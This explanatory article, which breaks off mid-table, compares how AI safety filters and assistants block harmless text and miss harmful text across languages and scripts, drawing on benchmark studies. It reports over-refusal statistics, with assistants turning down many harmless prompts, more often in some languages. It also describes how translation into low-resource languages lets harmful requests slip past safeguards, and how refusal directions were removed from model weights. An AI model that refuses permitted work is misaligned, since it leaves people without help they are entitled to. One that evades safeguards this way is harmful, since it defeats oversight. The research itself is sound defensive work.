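# Unequal false positive and evasion rates of AI safety filters across scripts and languages

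## What a safety filter does and how its errors are counted

A safety filter, also called a guard model, is a machine-learning model that runs alongside an AI assistant and scores text for harm. Depending on where it is placed, it scores the user's prompt, the assistant's reply, or the next action of an assistant that operates software for the user. If the score is too high, the system blocks the text or action. Some companies run their own filters behind their products. Others publish theirs for anyone to download, as Meta does with Llama Guard and Alibaba with Qwen3Guard. *BabelSafe* (2026) tests eleven multilingual filters, including both kinds.

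Every filter blocks some harmless text and passes some harmful text. Developers have built and tuned most filters mainly on English, and both error rates change when the text is in another language or script. The same filter can block an ordinary question in one language and pass it in another.

### One message through the system

Suppose a user writes to a company's customer-service assistant. An input filter scores the message first and, if the score is too high, blocks it before it reaches the assistant. If the message passes, the assistant may still decline to answer, because its developers trained it to refuse certain requests. If it does answer, an output filter scores the reply and can withhold it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this kind of arrangement for the OpenAI models sold through its Azure cloud service, where classifiers check both the prompt and the completion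 (the model's reply).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a variant described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). This filter scores the reply together with the prompt while the assistant is still writing, because a reply can look innocent without the question it answers. To save money, a small filter screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a larger and more accurate filter. The small filter can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check.

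A filter's block and the assistant's own refusal can look identical to the user, but they have different causes and remedies. An operator can change a filter's threshold in a minute, whereas the assistant's refusals come from its training. Researchers use the term "over-refusal" for cases where the assistant itself turns down a harmless request, so an over-refusal rate doesn't measure how often a separate filter blocks requests.

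Most research on safety in languages other than English concerns the assistant rather than a separate filter. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies found in a May 2025 search. They classified 42 by what was judged: 33 looked only at the model's response, three only at the prompt and two at both. More recently, human annotators in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) judged assistants' replies and found non-English safeguards slightly weaker than English ones, with the gap varying by type of harm. The best-known early result, from 2023, also concerns an assistant. Researchers found that translating harmful requests into languages with little training data weakened the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM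 Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. A separate filter might do better or worse than the assistant behind it in the same language.

### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

Most current filters are language models that developers have retrained to give a verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how the verdict becomes a number. The filter receives the text with an instruction to label it, say, "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces a label, the model assigns a raw value *z* to each possible next word. The score is the share that falls to "unsafe" once only the two labels remain in the running:

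p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

If the raw value for "unsafe" is 2 higher than the value for "safe", the score is about 0.88.

The threshold is the chosen score at or above which the system blocks. In their earlier experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the filter would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Microsoft instead grades text by severity, with a default threshold of "medium" for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm.

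Two rates describe a filter's errors at a fixed threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it passes. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, so a recall of 84% means a miss rate of 16%. When senders choose the form of their messages to get past the filter, the miss rate is called the evasion rate. Both are calculated the same way, but a test that uses only deliberate evasion does not measure the miss rate for people who are not trying to evade the filter.

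Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure separability, meaning how well the filter's scores separate harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one.

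A filter is well calibrated if its scores match how often messages are harmful, so that about nine in ten messages scored at 0.9 are harmful. A filter can rank messages perfectly and still be badly calibrated, because compressing all its scores into the range from 0.9 to 1 doesn't change their order. Liu and colleagues tested nine filters on twelve datasets and found that several gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. Even the best-calibrated filter on prompts had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Those filters are now old, but the distinction between ranking and calibration still matters across languages, because a filter may separate harmful from harmless text well in two languages while giving higher scores in one of them. Per-language calibration means adjusting the scores or the threshold separately for each language.

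### A count of a million messages

Error rates look small until one applies them to traffic that is almost all harmless. Take 1,000,000 messages of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful, and a filter with a miss rate of 16%. It blocks 8,400 harmful messages and passes 1,600. What happens to the other 990,000 depends on the false positive rate:

| | False positive rate 2% | False positive rate 7% |
|---|---|---|
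| Harmful messages blocked | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 19,800 | 69,300 |
| All blocks | 28,200 | 77,700 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | about 30% | about 11% |

At a false positive rate of 2%, seven in ten blocked messages are harmless. At 7%, nearly nine in ten are, and the filter blocks 49,500 more harmless messages without stopping any more harmful ones. If the two columns were two languages on the same service, speakers of the second would have harmless messages blocked three and a half times as often.

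Benchmarks tend to hide this because they contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. If half the messages in a test were harmful, the same two filters would be right in 98% and 92% of their blocks. The usual headline figure is F1, an average of recall and the share of blocks that are correct, weighted towards the lower of the two. The filters' F1 scores would be 90 and 88, which looks like a small difference.

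A real filter shows the same effect. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports results for a small multilingual filter on 29,053 responses in 17 languages, 16.6% of them unsafe. The filter made 1,482 false positives and 360 misses, for a false positive rate of about 6% and a miss rate of about 7.5%. Three in four of its blocks were correct on that test. If only 1% of traffic were harmful, the same two rates would make about 13% of blocks correct. Even that figure may be too high, because the filter's developers generated some of its training data from seeds gathered from failures on this benchmark.

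Companies that serve millions of people aim for far lower rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that their latest system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. That is 500 exchanges in a million, including both correct and mistaken flags. The filter's task is easier in one respect, because it covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A single rate for all traffic can also hide large differences between languages. If a language made up 1% of traffic and the filter flagged 5% of everything written in it and nothing else, the overall rate would still be 0.05%.

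### Languages, scripts and mixtures

Language and script are distinct. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali are all written in Devanagari, while Kashmiri is written in both the Arabic and Devanagari scripts. A filter's reported error rate for Kashmiri is therefore incomplete without the script used in the test.

Many people also type a language that has its own script in Latin letters, which produces romanised text. Code-mixed text combines words from two or more languages in one message. Hinglish is often both, with Hindi in Latin letters and English words among it. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) note in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* that a large share of Indian users type this way, and Lemofouet and colleagues likewise note that mixing languages is a common way of communicating in Africa. These are ordinary habits, even if a filter treats them as suspicious in themselves.

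Languages also differ enormously in how much training data exists for them. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text, measured in Wikipedia pages. Labelled data means examples that come with the right answer, such as messages that people have marked harmful or harmless. Krasnodębska and colleagues later used the same classes to see which languages the safety datasets cover.

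| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers | Safety datasets with at least one language of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion | 89.7% |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion | 69.2% |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | about 28 | 1.1 billion | 48.7% |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million | 28.2% |
| 1 | Bhojpuri, Cherokee, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion | 20.5% |
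| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 7.7% |

Low-resource languages are those with little digital text and little labelled data, roughly classes 0 to 2. They can still have many speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare an official language with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles to another with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. The classes date from 2020, and some languages will have moved up since.

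### Why English dominates

The plainest reason for the differences between languages is the supply of labelled examples. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers published at the main language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. In 2024 there were 118 English-only safety papers and 35 on other languages, and half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. Coverage of other languages is also thinner than the table suggests, because a dataset counts towards a class of languages even if it includes only one of them. Afrikaans appeared in only one of the surveyed papers, along with about thirty other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues found 111 languages across the datasets they reviewed, but many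 appeared only once. Commercial filters are similarly limited. Microsoft lists eight languages on which it specifically trained and tested its main text filters: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese.

Developers often fill the gap by machine-translating English data, which is cheap and keeps the labels. Krasnodębska and colleagues point out that this also introduces grammatical errors, shifts of meaning and examples that make little sense locally. Translated data also leaves out harms that nobody wrote about in English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a filter for Singapore whose developers found that naively translated training data made it worse. Tests are also built from translated English data. PolyGuardPrompts, the benchmark in the HaloGuard example above, consists of human-checked machine translations of an English-only collection, plus some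 naturally occurring multilingual conversations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the paper on that filter's predecessor, warns that a filter can score well in English but perform much worse in other languages because it was never trained on them.

A less visible cause is the tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces (tokens) a model works on. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which Churchill and Skiena (2026) explain in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. In English text, "s" and "h" soon merge into "sh", and later merges turn whole words into single tokens. If most of the text is English, most merges produce English tokens, and a word in a rarer script stays in fragments.

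Arimbur and colleagues compared token counts on 2,009 sentences with professional translations. With the tokeniser of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, the same content took 1.57 times as many tokens in Hindi as in English, 5.01 times in Odia and 13.7 times in Santali, which has its own script, Ol Chiki. Script does not explain all of the variation, since Mizo uses Latin letters and still took about twice as many tokens as English on every tokeniser they tried, while Simplified Chinese ranged from 5% fewer tokens than English to 40% more on the seven current tokenisers that Serval (2026) compared in *The Invisible Language Tax*. The choice of tokeniser can matter as much as the language. Serval found that Hindi needed 1.34 times the English count with Google's Gemma 3 and 4.56 times with Alibaba's Qwen3, and a filter built on either model would ordinarily keep its tokeniser. With GPT-4's older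 tokeniser, South Asian languages written in Latin letters took between a quarter and about half of the tokens they needed in their own scripts, but with GPT-4o's the two counts were close for most languages.

It is less certain how far this fragmentation causes filter errors. Serval cites work on 16 African languages in which finer splitting went with lower accuracy, but Arimbur and colleagues cite a study showing that fewer tokens alone do not make a better model. Both findings concern language models in general, not safety filters. The HaloGuard results suggest that data may matter more. Corrective training, which does not change the tokeniser, cut the multilingual filter's misses from 1,531 to 360, but false positives fell much less, from 1,999 to 1,482.

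## Why harmless text in other languages gets blocked

The best-documented case of a filter blocking harmless text in other languages is an early version of Astroware's HaloGuard. In early tests, a filter trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts far more often than English ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that, to catch more of them, the developers translated the harmful half of the training examples but left the harmless half in English. The resulting filter gave harmful scores close to 1 to harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

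### How a script becomes a sign of danger

A spurious correlation arises when a feature predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes the answer right. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages in English, plus Chinese translations of only the harmful ones. Half of the messages in Latin letters are harmful, but all of those in Chinese characters are, so Chinese characters predict harm in this data.

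Training adjusts the filter's weights to reduce a penalty, which is larger when the filter gives the correct label a lower probability. Treating Chinese characters as evidence of harm reduces the penalty on 1,000 messages and increases it on none. The filter could also learn what makes each Chinese message harmful, but that is harder and would barely reduce the penalty further once the script alone has brought it close to zero.

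When someone then writes about the weather in Chinese, the topic lowers the score, because the filter was trained on plenty of harmless small talk in English, but the script raises it much more. In the score formula given earlier, if the script adds 8 to the gap between the raw values for "unsafe" and "safe" and the topic subtracts 3, the gap is 5 and the score is about 0.993. Raising the threshold would do little good, because harmful Chinese messages also score near 1.

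Only a test that includes harmless Chinese text would reveal the fault. The usual tests would not, because English results stay the same and a test made only of harmful Chinese prompts would show a miss rate near zero, which looks like a success.

Adding a few harmless examples to the training data would not fix the problem. If the data contains ten harmless Chinese messages and 1,000 harmful ones, the odds are still 100 to 1 that a message in Chinese characters is harmful. With equal numbers of each, the script no longer predicts the label, so the filter can reduce its training loss only by using the content.

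### Ordinary text and text near the line

The HaloGuard developers call the blocking of the weather sentence a baseline false positive, meaning that the filter blocks ordinary text unrelated to anything harmful. A boundary false positive is a block on a harmless message that shares its subject or vocabulary with harmful ones, such as a question about chemical safety, a lawyer's question about weapons law or a request for help from someone thinking about self-harm.

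Filters can wrongly block harmless text because they associate the language itself with harm, or because they associate particular words with harm. Correcting these two errors requires different training data. Everyday harmless text in the language corrects the first, because it breaks the link between the language and the "harmful" label. It does little for the second, because a filter can learn that small talk is safe and still block every message containing the word "explosive". Correcting the second error requires harmless examples that use the same words as the harmful ones.

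Baseline faults and boundary errors affect different people. A baseline fault makes a product unreliable for everyone who writes in the affected language, whatever they use it for. Boundary errors mostly affect people with a legitimate reason to discuss dangerous subjects, such as nurses, journalists and security staff. Most published tests in other languages measure boundary errors, so they provide little evidence of how often a filter blocks a recipe or a homework question.

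### Translating both sides

To fix this, the developers included both harmful and harmless training examples in each language. They had already divided harmful requests into 2,416 narrow subcategories and written a harmless counterpart for each, on the same topic and with much of the same vocabulary but with a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or medical enquiry. They then translated the harmful examples and their counterparts into 46 languages. The final training set had about 1.23 million prompts, 37% of them in English.

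Translating harmful text on this scale caused several problems that could have created new spurious correlations. The developers first noticed one in Swahili, where the translation model had replied with a refusal in Swahili. An English keyword check missed the refusal, so it entered the data as a harmless example. The developers replaced the keyword check with one based on meaning, which converts each translation into a list of numbers and measures its similarity to 16 typical refusals. Real refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated them.

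Some translations into low-resource languages collapsed into repeated words, including more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. A second check removes these translations by measuring how often words and word pairs recur. Translation also tends to turn slang and clipped messages into formal prose, and a filter can respond to formality just as it responds to script. To prevent this shift, the translating model must first label the tone of the original and then match it.

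The last check applies only to harmful examples. A second language model compares each translation with the English and rejects it if the harmful request has become milder or vaguer. In a trial with Amharic, which is written in the Ge'ez script, this checker rejected 29 of 30 translations, although a manual review and the refusal check had confirmed they were accurate. The developers switched the checker off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

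If they had trusted the checker, it would have removed almost all the harmful Amharic and left in the harmless Amharic, which it did not check. A filter trained on such data could learn to treat Ge'ez script as a sign of safety, the reverse of the original fault. Without the checker, however, no automatic test confirms that a harmful Amharic example is still harmful after translation. The tools for checking data therefore work worst in the languages with the least data.

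In the final mixture, harmful text made up 25% to 36% of the translated groups and 45% of the English portion, according to the breakdown in *HaloGuard 1.0*, although the paper describes the harmful and harmless portions as roughly equal in each language. Part of the shortfall arose because the translation models refused to translate some harmful material, typically 5% to 20% of examples per language. Too much harmless text also weakened an earlier build, which caught less harmful text on English tests when translated harmless prompts reached about 66% of the pool.

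### What the repair achieved

HaloGuard comes in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Its developers tested the repaired filter on PolyGuardPrompts, the 17-language benchmark described earlier, using only the prompt labels. They report results by language group, but the benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi, its only Southeast Asian language is Thai, and its only language in Arabic script is Arabic.

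| Language | False positive rate, 0.8B | Miss rate, 0.8B | False positive rate, 4B | Miss rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

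The smaller filter blocks about two in three harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. Gaps of 40 points between languages are far too large to be chance, since the benchmark has roughly 1,700 items per language. The average across all languages, 23.9%, is close to the English rate, so the average alone doesn't show these gaps.

On the benchmark used for the other languages, English has a false positive rate of 22.1%. The European languages have lower rates, and Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, which don't use Latin letters, have about the same rate. The script shortcut therefore seems to have largely disappeared in those four languages, at least for prompts like these. The developers' conclusion that every group is far above the English rate is more pessimistic than their figures support. They compare each group with 4.3%, the rate the smaller filter achieved on a different set of English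 benchmarks.

Hindi and Thai need another explanation. The developers attribute the results for these languages to thin coverage, saying that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest harmful shares in the training data. But in the published breakdown, harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and 26.7% for the European group. A shortage of harmful examples would also be an odd reason for a filter to block harmless text. The Indic group did have the smallest share of everyday harmless text among the translated groups, at 15.9%, but the Southeast Asian group had 20.9%, almost the same as Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

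The filter blocks more harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai than in English, and it also misses more harmful ones. If it only gave higher scores to everything in those languages, it would miss fewer. Its scores therefore separate harmful from harmless text less well in Hindi and Thai, and no change of threshold would bring both errors down to the English level. The underlying model may handle the two languages less well, or the tokeniser may split their text into smaller pieces. Either would produce this pattern, but the developers tested neither.

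Mislabelled test prompts are a less likely cause. The filter's developers reviewed 1,420 of its errors on English benchmarks and judged that only 3% of the false positives were harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless, while 77% of the misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful. They applied their own rules and reviewed only English prompts. But most prompts in the multilingual benchmark are translations of the same English originals, so a wrong label should affect every language about equally.

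All of this comes from the developers' own report, whose figures are inconsistent. The 4B filter's false positive rate on English benchmarks is 3.5% in the abstract and one table, 4.7% in another table, and 2.4% in the discussion of other languages. These differences of a point or two are too small to overturn the finding for Hindi and Thai, but they make small differences between the other languages hard to trust. The developers also call the multilingual benchmark a true test on unfamiliar data, yet they modeled the style of their training examples on nearly 50,000 prompts from WildGuard, the English collection behind that benchmark, though only from its published training portion. The benchmark includes no African language, so the repair's effect on Amharic is unknown.

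### How often other filters block harmless text

Few developers publish false positive rates for text outside English, and fewer publish them by language. *BabelSafe* has the widest comparison of filters, covering the eleven mentioned earlier and two of its own, called BabelGuard. Its prompts are in English and 12 other language settings. The researchers generated the prompts directly in each language from local AI regulations and policy documents, which avoids translation artefacts.

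Nearly all of its harmless prompts are boundary cases. The simple ones are harmful requests changed just enough to be acceptable. The elaborate ones use professional or bureaucratic language and mention a restricted subject for a legitimate purpose.

| Filter | Simple prompts: false positive rate | Simple prompts: recall | Elaborate prompts: false positive rate | Elaborate prompts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
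| OpenAI omni-moderation | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 4% | 30% | 1% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 5% | 40% | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6% | 44% | 0% | 4% |
| BabelGuard 7B | 6% | 99% | 19% | 97% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 12% | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 13% | 83% | 5% | 57% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 16% | 59% | 0% | 14% |
| DuoGuard 1.5B | 19% | 35% | 10% | 21% |
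| PolyGuard-Qwen | 22% | 67% | 2% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 27% | 94% | 0% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46% | 46% | 45% | 47% |

A filter's low false positive rate means little without its recall. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless prompts because it blocked almost no prompts of any kind. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked harmful and harmless prompts equally often, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. Some of the low recall arises because these filters follow general lists of harms, while the test applies regional regulations. BabelGuard had an advantage because it was trained on prompts produced by the same process as the test prompts, and both BabelGuard 7B and gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each prompt.

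The researchers designed the elaborate harmless prompts to mislead filters that react to risky words. Most filters blocked fewer of these than of the simple harmless prompts, but they also caught far fewer harmful prompts written in the same style. Official-sounding language seems to have lowered the filters' scores for harmless and harmful prompts alike. Style can therefore act as a surface cue, as script does, but here it makes filters more likely to let text through. The exception was BabelGuard 7B, whose training included this style. It caught 97% of the harmful prompts and blocked 19% of the harmless ones.

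Llama Guard 4 blocked 13% of the harmless replies but only 3% of the harmful ones, and DuoGuard blocked 11% and 2%. The harmless replies begin by engaging with a harmful request and then steer towards something safe, which may explain why the filters blocked them more often than harmful replies that avoid openly malicious wording.

Some of these errors come more from uncertainty about the rule than about the language. The researchers trained BabelGuard 7B without a tenth of the rules, then tested it on prompts involving those rules. When they supplied the missing rule with the prompt, false positives on simple prompts fell from 16% to 9% and recall rose from 65% to 77%, whereas changing the threshold would have improved one but worsened the other.

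*BabelSafe* breaks down results by language only for BabelGuard 7B, and only as F1, the combined measure described earlier, so it gives no false positive rate for each language. Scores on simple prompts range from 0.95 in German, Korean and Spanish to 0.99 in French, with English at 0.96. On elaborate prompts they range from 0.88 to 0.93. This suggests that a filter trained on native text in all 13 settings can perform about equally well in them, but the languages all have plenty of text available, and F1 can stay the same while false positives rise and misses fall. Small differences would also be hard to interpret, because human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels only 81.6% of the time.

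Filters with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how often they block harmless text. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (November 2026) describe a family of small models designed to run on their company's planned chip, including a filter for six languages. The larger version of the filter came within one F1 point of the strongest openly available filter while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts. The comparison pools the six languages, so it doesn't show which speakers have their harmless text blocked most often.

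### Whether assistants refuse more in other languages

Research on assistants offers more detail by language, although it measures over-refusal rather than blocking by a separate filter. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to separate the effect of safety training from a model's general weakness in a language. They compared four open models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been removed by finding the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and removing it from the weights. Another model then judged which version answered harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts more helpfully. The "safety cost" in a language is how often the copy without refusals wins.

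They describe the cost as consistently higher outside English, but their results depend heavily on the model. Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the cost was 19.3 percentage points higher than in English for Google's Gemma 3 and 10.9 points higher for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For Meta's Llama 3.3 the difference was a negligible 0.6 points. For Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower than in English, because its safety training had less effect in other languages. Even for Gemma 3, the safety-trained version gave the better answer more often than not, both in English and in the other languages, so "cost" does not mean that safety training made the answers worse overall.

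Refusals are easier to compare with a filter's blocks. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts each safety-trained model refused on the hardest of the researchers' three sets.

| | English | Chinese | French | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 33 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 25 | 23 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 39 |
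| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 37 | 46 | 53 | 46 | 33 | 41 | 52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 17 | 22 | 15 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Gemma 3 refused 53 prompts in Vietnamese and 22 in English, a gap too large to be chance. Differences of only a few prompts could be. Script doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemma 3 refused more often in Vietnamese and French, which use Latin letters, than in Chinese, Korean or Thai. The amount of available text doesn't explain it either, because French has a great deal of it and Llama 3.3 still refused more than three times as many prompts in French as in English.

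The gap between English and other languages appears mainly in text near the line between harmful and harmless. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, the gap fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. In these models, then, the gap mostly affects people who write about sensitive subjects, whereas the HaloGuard fault affected every sentence in the wrong script.

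Several checks support the finding for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, about 70% of the gap remained. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the judge in about 90% of the cases where both picked a better answer. On the two easier sets of prompts, most of the drop in quality came from vaguer or less complete answers, and there were few extra refusals. A filter cannot make an answer vaguer or less complete, because it either blocks a text or lets it through.

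The researchers also trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same multilingual instructions, adding English safety examples to one and ordinary instructions to the other. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so safety training in English alone affected English most. This is only one small model, from a family that had already shown the same pattern, but it is evidence against the idea that English-centred training automatically causes over-blocking in other languages. HaloGuard's over-blocking began when its developers added other languages only to the harmful training examples.

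### Evidence from African languages

The premise that speakers of other languages face more refusals does worst in a test of African languages. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, had native speakers correct machine translations of 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. A judge model then sorted the assistants' replies into answers, refusals and "deflections", meaning replies that miss the point of the request or make no sense. These are the averages over the eight assistants with published results on the harmless prompts:

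| Language | Answered | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 48% | 13% |
| Swahili | 38% | 45% | 18% |
| Igbo | 34% | 41% | 24% |
| Hausa | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Amharic | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Chichewa | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| Yoruba | 29% | 33% | 38% |

Akinode and colleagues found that the assistants refused many harmless prompts, often close to half, even in English. Refusal rates did not differ clearly between English and the African languages, and on average were slightly lower in the latter. But the share of replies that did not address the prompt rose from 13% in English to 38% in Yoruba. Speakers of the African languages got fewer useful answers mostly because the assistants failed to follow their requests.

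The models varied considerably around these averages. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41 of the 100 prompts in English and 15 in Yoruba, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 72 in English and 59 in Yoruba. Of the eight models, only Claude Opus 4.8 refused more prompts in Amharic than in English, and by just three. All eight are at least a generation behind the current models.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. On replies to harmful prompts, where the researchers could compare its labels with those of native speakers, the labels matched 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic and 61% in Yoruba. Some Yoruba replies counted as deflections may be refusals. The high refusal rate in English also suggests that these prompts are unusually provocative or that the judge defines refusal broadly, so the differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves.

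### Where over-blocking is established

Results for assistants do not apply directly to filters. An assistant that fails to understand a message can give an irrelevant answer, as happened in Yoruba. A filter must score every message, and its scores for text in a language it handles poorly depend on the training examples it had in that language. If those examples were mostly harmful, as in HaloGuard's early design, unfamiliar text scores high and the filter blocks it. If they were mostly harmless, or there were none, the filter may well miss harmful text and produce very few false positives. Poor coverage of a language is therefore a reason to expect errors, but not over-blocking in particular.

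To show that a filter over-blocks a language, a test needs harmless prompts with the same content in that language and in English, scored by the same filter at the same threshold. HaloGuard's results meet that standard. They show that the filter over-blocks Hindi and Thai, but give no sign that it over-blocks the ten European languages. The results for the assistants Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 show a similar inequality on borderline prompts. There is no comparable evidence that filters in general block more harmless text in other languages than in English. For most filters in use, including nearly all of those in the *BabelSafe* comparison, nobody has published the false positive rates by language needed to answer the question.

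## Why harmful text can pass once it is translated

A good translation preserves the meaning of a harmful request but changes how a language model represents it. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and a filter classifies the text by which side of a learned boundary those numbers fall on. If the model handles both languages well, a sentence and its translation get similar numbers, so a boundary learned from English examples also works for the translation. If it handles the second language poorly, the translation can fall on the harmless side and pass the filter.

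### How the boundary fails

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, examined the activations of three small open assistants in 23 languages. The assistants refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They may have failed to recognise the harm in the prompts they didn't refuse, or recognised it and answered anyway.

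To find out, the researchers took the average activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *v* that points from harmless towards harmful. A new prompt with activations *h* then gets the score

s = h · v

which is higher the further the prompt lies in that direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the assistants' middle layers, refusals of harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two, so the assistants do depend on it to refuse.

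The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, although *v* was built without any text in those languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. But harmful prompts scored lower on average than in high-resource languages, and fewer reached the level at which the assistants refuse. Much of the information about harm remained after translation, in a weaker form. A filter with the same pattern would usually score harmful messages above harmless ones, but would still miss many harmful ones at a threshold chosen for English.

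A filter can also fail because nobody trained it to block harmful text in that language. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the English-only filter's early misses to this, and argues that the underlying model could handle the other languages. Misses fell after corrective multilingual training, which fits that explanation.

Filters trained on many languages can still miss harmful terms specific to one language, such as a slur that exists only in Khmer, because much of their training data is translated from English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes this problem in PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119.

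In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested eight open assistants on translated requests that contained either generic terms or real local groups, events and institutions. The local versions exposed some failures that plain translation missed, but they did not draw more harmful answers on average. On one of the two sets of requests, seven of the eight assistants gave fewer harmful answers to the local versions than to the translated ones. The local set was smaller and more selective, so this is not a strict comparison.

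### Separating the assistant, the prompt and the language

A single failure rate for each language mixes these causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions. Here the students are AI assistants, the questions are harmful prompts, and a right answer is a safe one. The study therefore measures the assistants' own refusals and does not test a separate filter.

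The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five families, most at four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times in each language, producing about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe, and two human evaluators agreed with its verdicts 93% and 97% of the time on a sample of 300.

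The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The configuration's general robustness |
| δ | How much more or less robust the configuration is in this language than in English |
| β | The prompt's hardness in English: how readily it draws an unsafe answer |
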